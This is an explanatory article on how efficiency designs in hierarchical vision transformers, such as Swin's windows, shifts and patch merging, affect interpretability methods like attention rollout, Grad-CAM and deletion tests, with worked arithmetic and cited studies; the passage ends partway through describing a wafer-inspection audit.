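# Computational efficiency and interpretability in hierarchical deep learning models

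## What is made cheaper, and what does it mean to trace a network's computation?

Deep learning models are neural networks, which compute their outputs through long chains of simple arithmetic. The numbers that control this arithmetic, called weights, are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. Computational efficiency concerns how much arithmetic, memory and time a network needs to produce one output. Interpretability is the study of why the network produced that output and how its internal computation produced it. Most ways of making a network more efficient also change the computation that interpretability researchers are trying to understand.

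Engineers try to reduce the computation in deep learning models because the models are large and people run them many times. Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, put the largest publicly known language models of late 2025 at around a trillion weights, and they expect this repeated use to take more computing power than training. Engineers reduce computation by limiting which parts of the input the network compares with each other, which parts of the network run at all, or how finely the network represents the input. Hierarchical models do the last of these by design, because they work in stages and each stage holds a coarser version of the input than the one before.

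### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

Almost all current language models and many image models are based on the transformer, a design from 2017. A transformer takes its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and small square patches of pixels in images. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers, which the network revises layer by layer. The layers alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each token's vector separately.

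Attention works as follows. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair. A function called softmax converts each token's row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the token's new information is the sum of all the values, multiplied by those weights. In symbols, with Q, K and V for the stacked queries, keys and values and d for the length of a key:

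Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The softmax term is the attention matrix, a table of weights that shows how much each token draws on every other token. In a sentence where "it" refers to a cat, the row for "it" might have a large weight in the column for "cat". A layer usually has several heads, which run this calculation in parallel, each with its own matrices. Language models that generate text apply a mask, which sets the weight on every later token to zero.

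Attention takes a lot of computation because it compares every pair of tokens. An attention matrix for 1,000 tokens has a million entries, and one for 2,000 tokens has four million, so doubling the input quadruples this part of the work. The growth is steeper for images, because doubling both the height and the width of a picture gives four times as many patches and therefore sixteen times as many pairs.

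Each layer adds its result to the vector it started from, and this habit of adding makes transformers easier to analyse than one might fear. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. For a network of L layers, the final vector h is

h = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

where h₀ is the token's starting vector. Researchers say that a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the total by a matrix, and that it "writes" when it adds its output back. Since the total is a sum, an investigator can split the final vector into one contribution per component. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) carries this to its limit with a coupling score for every pair of components in which one can write something that the other later reads.

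Elhage and colleagues show that an attention head's work also splits into two parts. The attention matrix determines which tokens the head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it moves. An attention matrix alone therefore doesn't show what information the head moved.

### The Swin Transformer and its arithmetic

Image networks have long been hierarchical. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across a picture, and each filter produces a grid of responses called a feature map. Later layers use smaller grids with more filters. The first vision transformers instead used a single coarse grid of tokens in every layer. Liu, Lin and colleagues' *Swin Transformer* restored the hierarchy and reduced the computation needed for attention.

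Their smallest model, Swin-T, divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. That gives a grid of 56 by 56, or 3,136 tokens, and a linear layer turns each patch into a vector of C = 96 numbers. The model then restricts attention to square windows of M by M tokens, with M = 7, so that a token exchanges information only with the 49 tokens of its own window (itself included). For a grid of h by w tokens, Liu and colleagues give the cost of one attention layer, leaving out the softmax, as

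- global attention: 4hwC² + 2(hw)²C
- windowed attention: 4hwC² + 2M²hwC

The shared term, 4hwC², counts the operations in four matrix multiplications per token (the query, key, value and final output). The other term counts the operations on pairs of tokens, once to compute their attention scores and once to sum the values. In global attention, each of the hw tokens attends to all hw tokens, so this term grows with the square of hw. If attention is restricted to windows, each token attends to only M² tokens, and since M is fixed, total computation grows in proportion to the size of the image.

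In the first stage of Swin-T, the shared term is about 116 million operations per layer. The pairwise term is about 1,888 million with global attention and 29.5 million with windows, a 64-fold reduction that equals the number of windows. Including the shared term, the totals are about 2.0 billion and 145 million, so the whole layer needs about 14 times fewer operations with windows. The first stage has two such layers, which would need about 4.0 billion operations with global attention, compared with 4.5 billion per image for the entire Swin-T.

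The saving shrinks quickly in later stages, as the same formulas show:

| Stage | Grid of tokens | Numbers per token | Windows | Pairwise cost, global (millions) | Pairwise cost, windowed (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 96 | 64 | 1,888 | 29.5 |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 192 | 16 | 236 | 14.8 |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 384 | 4 | 29.5 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 768 | 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

By the fourth stage, a single window covers the whole grid, so windowed attention is the same as global attention. The window restriction therefore matters to an investigator only in the earlier stages, where the tokens are small and numerous.

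With fixed windows alone, no information would pass between the 64 windows until the first change of stage. Swin therefore alternates two kinds of block. The first divides the grid into regular windows starting from the top-left corner, computes attention inside each window, adds the result to the stream, and then applies an MLP and adds that result too. The second does the same with the window borders moved by half a window, rounded down, which for M = 7 is three tokens along each axis, so neighbouring tokens that a border had separated now share a window. When Liu and colleagues trained a version without the shift, accuracy on ImageNet classification fell from 81.3 to 80.2 per cent, and the object detection score fell from 50.5 to 47.7.

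The network performs patch merging between stages. It joins the four vectors from each 2 by 2 group of neighbouring tokens end to end into one of length 4C, then multiplies that by a learned matrix to get a vector of length 2C. A quarter of the tokens remain, each with twice as many numbers. After three merges, every token represents an area of 32 by 32 pixels. Merging also makes the residual stream harder to trace. Contributions to the stream simply add up within a stage, but to follow one into the next stage, an investigator has to pass it through the merging matrix, where it mixes with contributions from three neighbouring tokens. Each merge halves the total number of values, so later layers cannot in general recover the four separate vectors.

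The number of operations alone does not determine how fast a network runs. Liu and colleagues also built a version that centred a window on each token. It was as accurate as Swin-T (81.4 per cent), but even with a specially written routine it processed 488 images a second, compared with Swin-T's 755. Swin-T is faster because all tokens in a window share the same keys, and graphics processors fetch shared data far more efficiently. Hardware therefore influences which restrictions engineers choose, and so what is left for others to interpret.

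### Four kinds of sparsity

Windows are one kind of sparsity. An array is sparse if most of its entries are zero, and a computation is sparse if it skips most of its possible steps. The term refers to at least four different things in this field.

In sparse attention, a mask removes most pairs of tokens before the softmax. Tasou and colleagues distinguish masks that a designer fixes in advance, such as Swin's windows or the sliding windows of some language models, from masks that the network learns in training or computes separately for each input.

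A mixture-of-experts layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a small router selects only a few of them to run for each token. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (2026) describes this sparsity as coarse-grained because the network skips whole blocks of neurons at once.

A network has sparse weights when most of its connections are exactly zero, usually because engineers have pruned those that mattered least. Sparsity does not guarantee speed. Allowing zeros anywhere in a weight matrix gives the strongest compression, but Tasou and colleagues report that routines for such matrices can be disappointingly slow. Nvidia's hardware supports a regular pattern, with two nonzero weights in every group of four, and does arithmetic on it nearly twice as fast.

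Activation sparsity concerns the outputs of neurons on a particular input. The common activation function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so many neurons contribute nothing to a given token and the next layer can skip them. There is a lot to skip because a layer can process far more activations than it has weights. In an example from Tasou and colleagues, one early layer of Inception-V3, a convolutional network, has 9,216 weights but takes in and outputs about 1.4 million activations for each image.

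These savings can be combined. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) measured activation sparsity in models including Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with 128 experts in each layer, and found that the individual experts reach levels comparable to those of ordinary dense models. A token in such a model uses only a few experts, and only some of the neurons in each.

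The difficulty of tracing a computation depends a good deal on when the parts to skip are chosen. Pruned weights, fixed windows and masks learned in training are the same for every input, so an investigator can map the remaining connections once. Routers, inactive neurons and masks computed for each input in effect produce a different network each time, so the investigator has to map the connections again for every input. Quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision, is often listed with these techniques, but it is not a form of sparsity because the network still performs all the operations.

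### The same function, or another one

Some optimisations don't change the function a network computes, so the same input gives the same output, apart from rounding. Others replace the function with a different one, in the hope that it is nearly as good.

Swin's windows change the function the network computes, because they remove pairs of tokens that global attention would have compared. Its method for computing shifted windows leaves the function unchanged. In a grid of 8 by 8 tokens, regular windows of 4 by 4 form four equal squares. Shifting the windows by two tokens divides the grid into nine pieces, with one full window in the middle and eight smaller ones around the edge. Padding all nine to full size would take 2.25 times the computation. Liu and colleagues instead roll the grid so that rows pushed off the top reappear at the bottom and columns pushed off the left reappear at the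 right. The eight small pieces then fit into three full windows, and a mask stops tokens from different pieces from interacting. Swin-T runs 13 per cent faster this way than with padding and produces the same outputs. However, the attention matrices list the tokens in rolled order, so anyone who extracts them has to restore the original order.

The fused kernel, a routine that computes attention without storing the attention matrix, also leaves the network's function unchanged. Pruning and quantization change it. Exploiting activation sparsity may or may not change it. Skipping a neuron whose output is exactly zero has no effect, but many language models use activation functions that are smoother than ReLU and produce small values instead of zeros. Skipping neurons with these small outputs only approximates the original function.

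Two forms of a network can compute the same function without being equally easy to read. Elhage and colleagues expected that the most readable form of a computation would usually differ from the most efficient one, and attention heads are an example. What a head moves from one token to another is easier to see when its value and output matrices are multiplied into one. In a network with vectors of 768 numbers and heads of 64, the two separate matrices hold 98,304 entries and their product holds 589,824. No one would run the network in that form, but the head computes exactly the same function. Some of the conflict between speed and readability is therefore only a matter of notation, and an analyst can remove it by rewriting the matrices. Rewriting cannot do the same for a window or a merge, because these change what the network computes.

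### Attribution and mechanism

Explaining a network can mean two things. Attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to an output, often shown as a heatmap over an image. One simple method computes the gradient, which is how much the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. A mechanistic account describes the steps in between, including what the internal vectors represent and which components transform them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require such an account to deal with the network's internals and to rest on interventions, in which researchers alter a component and observe the effect. The two kinds of explanation overlap, since researchers can also compute attribution scores for internal components. But a change that makes a network more efficient may interfere with one and not the other, because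 a heatmap requires some way to trace the output back to the pixels, while a mechanistic account requires parts that researchers can isolate and describe.

Either sort of explanation may look right and still be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model relied on. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "boat" and the heatmap highlights the hull. If covering the hull barely changes the score, while covering the water lowers it sharply, the heatmap is plausible but unfaithful. (This test is imperfect, because covering part of a photograph with a grey rectangle produces an image unlike any in the training data.) The concern is practical, since some attribution methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, according to findings cited by Barez and colleagues. If a heatmap stays much the same when the weights change, it can hardly show what the model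 learned, however well it outlines the boat.

Mechanistic work usually aims to find a circuit. One can draw a transformer as a graph, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes and an arrow wherever the output of one can reach another. The graph has many arrows because each component's output stays in the residual stream and is available to all later components, not only those in the next layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph responsible for a given behaviour.

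The standard small example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Give the network the sequence A B C A B, and it predicts C. Two heads do the work:

1. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so that the position of C now also carries the mark "preceded by B".
2. At the second B, a head in the second layer has a query that matches this mark. Its attention weight therefore falls on C, and it raises the score of C as the next token.

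Neither head would be enough alone, and a heatmap over the input would show at most that the first C mattered. To check a proposed circuit, researchers use activation patching, in which they replace a component's output with the one it gave on a different input and measure how far the prediction moves. A circuit is necessary if disabling it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while the rest of the network runs on substituted values. A circuit is commonly called faithful if it is both. Barez and colleagues note that real circuits are seldom both faithful and small, and that they typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour.

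What the parts of a circuit represent is a harder matter, and here a network's own economy gets in the way. One would like each neuron to stand for one concept. Many respond to several unrelated ones, and a leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more concepts than the network has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in a network small enough to draw. They trained it to compress five input features into two numbers and then to rebuild all five, with a ReLU at the end. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. (Sparsity here describes the data, not the network.)

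The pentagon works because its errors are small and rare. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if each direction has length one, a feature of strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the two directions further away. A small negative offset cancels the 0.31, and the ReLU then removes the negative values. But when two features on either side of a third are active together, the third registers at 0.62, and some of that survives into the output even though the feature is absent. If features seldom occur together, these errors do little harm, and the network can represent three more features. The arrangement is a bigger problem for a person reading the network, because neither of the two numbers means anything by itself.

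Elhage and colleagues suggested that practical networks may noisily imitate much larger, sparser ones. Superposition would then be a kind of compression that arises during training without being designed in. They cautioned that it was very unclear how far their toy-model results apply to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can come to respond to several concepts even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

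## Why do attention maps break down when attention is split into windows?

Attention matrices look much easier to read than neurons in superposition, because the network computes them anyway and each row is a set of shares that sum to one, but each matrix covers only one layer. By the upper layers, every token carries information from many others, so a large weight on the token at position 5 need not mean that the word or patch at position 5 mattered. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which combines the matrices of all layers to trace the weights back to the input. Rollout has since become a standard method for transformers, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), but it relies on properties that the Swin Transformer lacks.

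### Attention rollout, step by step

The original vision transformer and many text classifiers add a class token to the input. This token stands for no patch or word, and the classifier reads only its final vector. For such a model, rollout takes four steps:

1. Average the attention matrices of all heads in a layer. Call the result W.
2. Mix W in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere: A = 0.5W + 0.5I. The identity stands for the residual connection, through which every token keeps its own vector.
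3. Multiply the mixed matrices of all L layers, with the last layer on the left: R = A_L ⋯ A₂A₁.
4. Read the class token's row of R. It holds one number per input token, and laid over the image these numbers form the attention map.

The multiplication gives each patch a score by summing the contributions of every route from that patch to the class token. Suppose the class token gives patch 7 a weight of 0.6 in layer 2, and patch 7 gives patch 3 a weight of 0.5 in layer 1. After mixing, these weights are 0.3 and 0.25, so this route contributes 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 to the score of patch 3.

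Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, the model should rely on "key". They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between these measurements and the class token's attention was 0.29 for raw attention in the final layer and 0.71 for rollout. The improvement was much smaller on a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of sentences, where they compared the scores with input gradients and the correlation rose from 0.09 to 0.13.

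Some of rollout's weaknesses exist in every transformer. It leaves out much of the network, and Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, list the value and output matrices, normalization and the MLPs among the omissions. They decline to treat rollout scores as faithful attributions. The equal mix in step 2 is also a convention, since attention and the residual connection may not contribute equally to a token's new vector.

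### What Swin removes

Swin doesn't meet rollout's requirements because it has no class token, each of its attention matrices covers only one window, and the matrices of different stages cover different numbers of tokens. Rasoulian, Salari and Xiao (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Intracranial Hemorrhage Segmentation using Head-Wise Gradient-Infused Self-Attention Maps*, encountered all three problems when they tried to draw attention maps for brain scans. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 attribution methods on eight image models and marked rollout as undefined on six of the seven transformers, including Swin.

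"Undefined" is too strict a term, because some obstacles are much more serious than others. A row of eight tokens can illustrate this. Each window holds four tokens, the shift is two tokens, and the network merges neighbouring tokens in pairs after one regular and one shifted layer. Apart from the sizes, this is the first stage of Swin-T in one dimension. As in Swin, the network rolls the row for the shifted layer, and a mask blocks attention between tokens 7 and 8 and tokens 1 and 2.

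| Step | Groups that exchange information | Where information from token 1 can be afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Regular windows | 1–4 and 5–8 | Tokens 1–4 |
| Shifted windows | 1–2, 3–6 and 7–8 | Tokens 1–6 |
| Merging in pairs | 1+2, 3+4, 5+6 and 7+8 | Merged tokens 1–3 |

Information from token 1 can reach the first three merged tokens but not the fourth. Tokens 5 and 6 receive it from tokens 3 and 4 in the shifted layer. Tokens 7 and 8 attend only to each other in that layer, and before it they had exchanged information only with tokens 5 and 6.

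Rollout still works up to the merge. An investigator can write each layer's small tables into an 8 by 8 matrix, with the tokens in their original order and a zero wherever two tokens share no window. If every token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it may attend to, multiplying the two mixed matrices gives the original token 1 a share of 0.5 in the vector at position 1 and 0.25 in the vector at position 2.

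The calculation cannot continue past the merging step, which computes the first merged token as M₁x₁ + M₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the vectors at positions 1 and 2, and M₁ and M₂ are the two halves of the learned merging matrix. (Swin also normalizes the vectors here, which the example leaves out.) The next layer's attention matrix is 4 by 4 and the product so far is 8 by 8, so they cannot be multiplied. Connecting them would take a 4 by 8 matrix showing how much each token in a pair contributes to the merged token, and no attention matrix contains those shares.

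We can't infer each original token's share in the merged token from the attention weights. If M₂ were zero, the merged token would depend only on the vector at position 1, and original token 1 would have a share of 0.5. If M₁ were zero, its share would be 0.25. The attention weights before the merge are the same in both cases. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) also distinguish windows and shifts, which only reorder tokens, from merges, which apply a learned linear map.

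The missing class token is a smaller problem. Swin averages its final tokens before it classifies the image, so an investigator can average the rows of R instead of reading a single one. The choice of row hardly matters when the rows are nearly identical. Biccari and colleagues measure the distance between the two most different rows on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no source in common). In transformers they trained to predict people's age from metabolic measurements, this distance shrank with depth until the rows were nearly identical. Windows delay that convergence; in the eight-token example, positions 1 and 8 still have no source in common after both layers, so the distance remains 1.

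### Averaging across the merge

Nguyen, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Inspecting Explainability of Transformer Models with Additional Statistical Information*, filled the gap with the simplest available guess, averaging the corresponding rows of the running product wherever Swin merges tokens. In the eight-token example, this would give token 1 a share of (0.5 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.375 in the first merged token, regardless of the values in the merging matrix. They started from a variant of rollout by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, discards negative results and then averages over the heads. The gradients make the map specific to one class, which plain rollout can't do.

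Nguyen and colleagues' first maps were useless because all the relevance gathered in the four corners of the image. This happened even when they began the calculation at the final layer, where there was no merging and therefore no averaging, so they attributed it to layer normalization. Before each attention layer, Swin subtracts the mean from every token's vector and divides the result by its standard deviation. A token with a large standard deviation is therefore much smaller when it enters attention, while the residual connection carries it forward at full size, and rollout does not account for this difference. They found that tokens from the corner patches had much larger standard deviations than the rest, so they divided each column of the attention matrix by its token's standard deviation before adding the identity.

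They tested the maps in two ways. The segmentation test compared the highlighted region with the object's true outline using mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area the two regions share by the total area they cover. The perturbation test removed parts of the image in order of relevance and measured how much accuracy remained. With a good map, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant parts are removed first and slowly when the least relevant parts are removed first.

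| Model and method | mIoU | Accuracy score, most relevant removed first | Accuracy score, least relevant removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, no correction | 39.06 | 43.17 | 57.11 |
| Swin, corrected | 49.38 | 37.83 | 62.11 |
| Swin, corrected, with another layer | 54.19 | 35.98 | 66.87 |
| Plain ViT, no correction | 58.34 | 17.32 | 54.61 |
| Plain ViT, corrected | 62.95 | 17.10 | 55.40 |

The correction added about ten points of mIoU on Swin and fewer than five on a plain vision transformer (ViT). Even with another layer, the map for Swin scored almost nine points below the corrected map for the plain model. The perturbation scores also favor the plain model, where the gap between the two orders of removal is 38 points, compared with 31 in the best case for Swin. This comparison is shaky, however, because one model may tolerate missing patches better than the other.

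The largest improvement came from fixing a fault that rollout has in any transformer with layer normalization. The evidence on the averaging rule is weaker. Including another layer raised the score by five points, which suggests that averaging preserves some useful information, but Nguyen and colleagues did not compare it with other ways of dividing credit.

Rasoulian and colleagues avoided the need for the missing table. For each window, they averaged the attention weights over all the tokens doing the attending, which left one number per location for how much attention it received. They put the windows and shifts back in place, multiplied the regular and shifted maps, enlarged the results to the size of the image and multiplied them across stages. On CT scans, the resulting maps outlined bleeding in the brain with a mean Dice score of 0.44 (Dice is another measure of overlap, with a maximum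 of 1). That was about as good as standard segmentation networks trained on full outlines, although this Swin model had learned only from labels for whether bleeding was present. The method is impressive for finding bleeding, but it traces the computation less well than rollout because averaging over the attending tokens discards the record of which token received the information. In the eight-token row, such a map could not show that token 1 never reaches the fourth merged token.

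A third option is to leave out the early stages. Fernando, Ginige and colleagues (2026) did this in *CanopyFormer* with SegFormer, a hierarchical model that shortens the list of keys and values instead of splitting the grid into windows. Its attention matrices are rectangular in the first three stages and square only in the last, so they ran a gradient-weighted rollout on the last stage alone. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, that leaves a grid of 8 by 8 squares. To check what this lost, they compared each stage's raw attention with the true outlines of forest in aerial photographs. The correlation was 0.52 in the last stage and at most 0.19 in the others. By that standard the early stages add little, although a weak correlation with forest outlines doesn't show that the model didn't use those stages. In their published example, the map for the ordinary SegFormer was also concentrated in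 a corner of the image, and again the calculation didn't include a merge.

### A hierarchy that is easier to follow

A model can use coarser stages without becoming harder to trace. *Nested Hierarchical Transformer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces NesT, a model that divides the image into separate blocks and runs ordinary transformer layers inside each one, without shifting the blocks. Between stages, it merges every four neighbouring blocks into one, so a three-stage model has 16 blocks, then four, then one, and the blocks form a tree.

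GradCAT, their method for interpreting the model, follows a path down this tree. At the top, it combines the feature map with the gradient of the class score, averages the result over each quarter of the image and picks the quarter with the highest value. It then repeats the calculation inside that quarter, one stage down. Two choices lead from the whole image to one of the 16 blocks. The method uses no attention matrices, so it doesn't need the shares that are missing at a merge.

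In the eight-token row, attention is easier to trace without a shift. If both layers used the regular windows, tokens 1–4 and 5–8 would stay separate until after the merge, so the third merged token could contain information only from tokens 5–8. With the shift, it can contain information from all eight tokens. A path that led to the third merged token would still end at tokens 5 and 6, even if the evidence came from token 1.

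Zhang and colleagues give the example of a photograph labeled "lighter", a class that also includes matches. The match is at the bottom right, but GradCAT's path led to a red light at the upper left. The model gave the correct answer for what looks like the wrong reason, which its accuracy score would not show. In a blog post with the same title, Zhang (2022) adds the example of a wooden spoon on a wooden table, where all four branches had similar values because the table and spoon have similar textures. GradCAT still has to choose one branch, so the near tie is visible in the values at the nodes but not in the path.

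The blog post overstates the separation between branches when it describes every node in the tree as independent. When NesT joins blocks, it applies a small convolution and then keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood. Both operations reach slightly across the borders between blocks, so a branch contains some information from its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues found this exchange important for accuracy. The case for GradCAT also rests on worked examples, with no deletion test to check whether the chosen block drove the prediction. Still, a NesT with 38 million weights matched the 83.3 per cent ImageNet accuracy of a Swin with 88 million, so a fast hierarchical model can be accurate without the crossings that make Swin hard to trace.

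### Did attention explain anything before?

Jain and Wallace's 2019 argument that attention weights are not explanations, even where nothing obstructs reading them, casts doubt on all this effort. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) recounts their finding that very different attention distributions could lead to equivalent predictions, from which they concluded that no particular set of weights could be called the reason for a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can offer one plausible explanation without being the only one. The early studies have limited reach because most of them tested encoder models on classification tasks, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes in extending the question to models that generate text.

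Later results for images mostly favour the sceptics. In the benchmark by Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, rollout could be applied to only one model, a plain ViT. The highest point of the rollout map fell inside the box around the object in 64 per cent of images, compared with 61 per cent for a random point. Rollout's maps were the most stable of any method under small changes to the image, but this is weak evidence in their favour because they were nearly flat.

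Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, got a better result for rollout on maps of defects in silicon wafers. They deleted pixels in order of their score and measured how much of the model's confidence remained, so a lower number means a more faithful explanation. Rollout on a plain ViT scored 0.211, while Grad-CAM, which uses a late feature map, scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on Swin and two convolutional networks. But the ranking reversed when they blurred the deleted pixels instead of setting them to zero, so these results can't settle whether rollout is faithful.

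Fernando and colleagues trained SegFormer to make its attention match the forest outlines. The share of the forest that the map covered rose from 3 to 75 per cent, which made the map look like a good explanation. But deleting the quarter of the patches with the most attention lowered the model's forest score by only 12.1 per cent, compared with 33.0 per cent for patches chosen at random. They suggest that the map may favour the interior of the forest, where losing a patch does little harm because its neighbours support the same prediction, but they have not tested this. For the ordinary SegFormer, deleting the most attended patches did about as much damage as deleting random ones.

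Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023), in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, accept that attention alone is insufficient and change the model. They rebuild every component, including the MLPs, so that it acts as a matrix for any given image. The product of these matrices reproduces the model's output exactly. Rollout imitates this product using only attention matrices. Such a model has to be trained from the start, so the approach cannot explain a Swin that is already in use.

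If the sceptics are right, rollout was of doubtful value anyway, so little is lost when it fails on Swin. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, even considers local windows an aid to interpretation. Singh rates Longformer, a language model with windowed attention, 7 out of 10 and the standard transformer 6, because local windows make patterns simpler to analyse. These are one person's ratings, and Singh warns that visible weights are not causal explanations. Still, the view is compatible with everything above, because a table for one window of 49 tokens is easier to read than one for all 3,136 tokens of Swin's first stage, but difficult to connect with the tables of later stages.

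Windows also give evidence about which patches can't have influenced each other, and this evidence doesn't depend on the dispute over attention weights. In a plain vision transformer, the softmax gives every patch a positive weight, so any patch may have influenced any other after one layer, and the attention matrices can't rule out any influence. In Swin-T, after the two layers of the first stage, a patch can have influenced at most 14 by 14 of the 56 by 56 tokens, a sixteenth of the grid, whatever the weights are. Jain and Wallace's alternative distributions would have to stay within the same windows. Merging preserves this limit because it always joins the same four neighbours, even if their shares are unknown. The limit disappears as the windows come to cover more of the image, and by the third layer of the third stage, every patch can have reached every token.

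## What does a heatmap lose when the network lowers its resolution?

Grad-CAM avoids the missing shares at Swin's merges by starting after the last merge. It uses the network's last feature map and its gradients and needs no attention matrices, so it runs on Swin without modification. But its heatmap starts from the coarsest grid in the network.

### Grad-CAM and the size of a cell

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed the method for convolutional networks, but it works on any layer that arranges its values in a spatial grid. The last layer of Swin-T holds 768 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. Let A_k(i, j) be the value of map k in cell (i, j), y the score of the class before the softmax, and Z the number of cells. The first formula gives each feature map a weight, which is its average gradient:

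α_k = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

The second adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero, so that only cells that count in favour of the class remain:

L(i, j) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j))

The heatmap has one value per cell. Software enlarges it to fit over the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the values in the nearest cells.

The first formula already discards some spatial detail. Suppose a feature map affects the class score through a single cell, with a gradient of 4.9 there and zero in the other 48. Averaged over all 49 cells, its weight is 0.1. The second formula applies that weight everywhere, so the map gets credit in cells where it had no effect. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) shows that the averaging is harmless only when the gradient is the same in every cell. Swin comes close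 to this case because it averages its final tokens before a linear classifier, which gives every cell of the normalized final grid the same gradient. The grid's low resolution is therefore a more serious limit for Swin than the averaging.

If each cell of the final map covers 32 by 32 pixels, a 224-pixel image ends as 7 by 7 cells, so 49 numbers determine the colours of 50,176 pixels. A 64-pixel image ends as only 2 by 2 cells. Enlarging the map adds no information, because every new value is a mixture of the old ones. In a 2 by 2 map, the middle of the image gets the average of all four values, which is never higher than the largest of them. The map therefore cannot have its only peak at the centre, even if the network relied only on that part of the image.

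When we enlarge a heatmap, we also assume that each cell's content came from the pixels beneath it. By the last stage of Swin, attention has spread information from every patch to every token, so a bright cell at the upper left may hold information from the lower right.

Making a finer map requires information that the coarse map doesn't contain. Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged map by a pixel-level gradient image to bring out details such as the stripes of a cat. They also report that these gradient images look nearly identical for different classes, so the fine detail is not specific to "cat" in the way the coarse region is. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes two other methods. Augmented Grad-CAM runs the network on transformed copies of the image and combines the coarse maps, which adds information because each copy lines up differently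 with the grid. F-CAM attaches a trained decoder that also relies on general assumptions about images, and some of its sharpness may come from those assumptions.

A heatmap can instead be made from an earlier layer. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that shallow layers offer maps of 56 by 56 cells, but that these are often noisy and distinguish classes less well. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues combine layers, and argue that this should help mainly when the target occupies fewer than about four cells of the coarse map. They tested this prediction on brain scans, where tumours fill a few per cent of the image, and on ordinary photographs. Combining layers raised the share of maps whose highest point fell on the target by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest. This is good evidence that the grid limits where a map's highest point can fall,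 but that point can fall on a tumour even when the model ignored the tumour.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers test reliance directly by changing the image and running the model again. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined the two standard tests. The deletion test removes pixels, most important first, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. Its score is the area under the curve (AUC), and lower is better. The insertion test starts from an empty or heavily blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order, so a higher AUC is better.

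Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to stop penalizing explanations that differ from a person's. If a classifier recognizes a car partly by the road, a map that highlights the road is correct, but it scores badly against a box drawn around the car.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion scores improve as a heatmap becomes sharper, while insertion scores improve as it spreads out. This puts a coarse map at a disadvantage in the deletion test, so both scores are worth checking.

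### An audit on silicon wafers

The audit by Jia and colleagues, whose deletion scores for rollout came up earlier, is the most detailed study of how these tests treat a hierarchical transformer. They used wafer maps, which record the chips on a silicon wafer that passed or failed inspection. The collection has about 173,000 labelled maps in nine classes, such as a ring of failures at the edge, a cluster in the centre or no defect pattern. They shrank each map to 64 by 64 pixels and trained four kinds of model from scratch, three times each with different random seeds:

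- DenseNet121, a convolutional network without attention
- ResNet18 with CBAM, a convolutional network with added attention modules
- Swin-Tiny, with windows of 4 by 4 tokens and a final grid of 2 by 2
- ViT-Tiny, a plain vision transformer with 16 by 16 patches throughout

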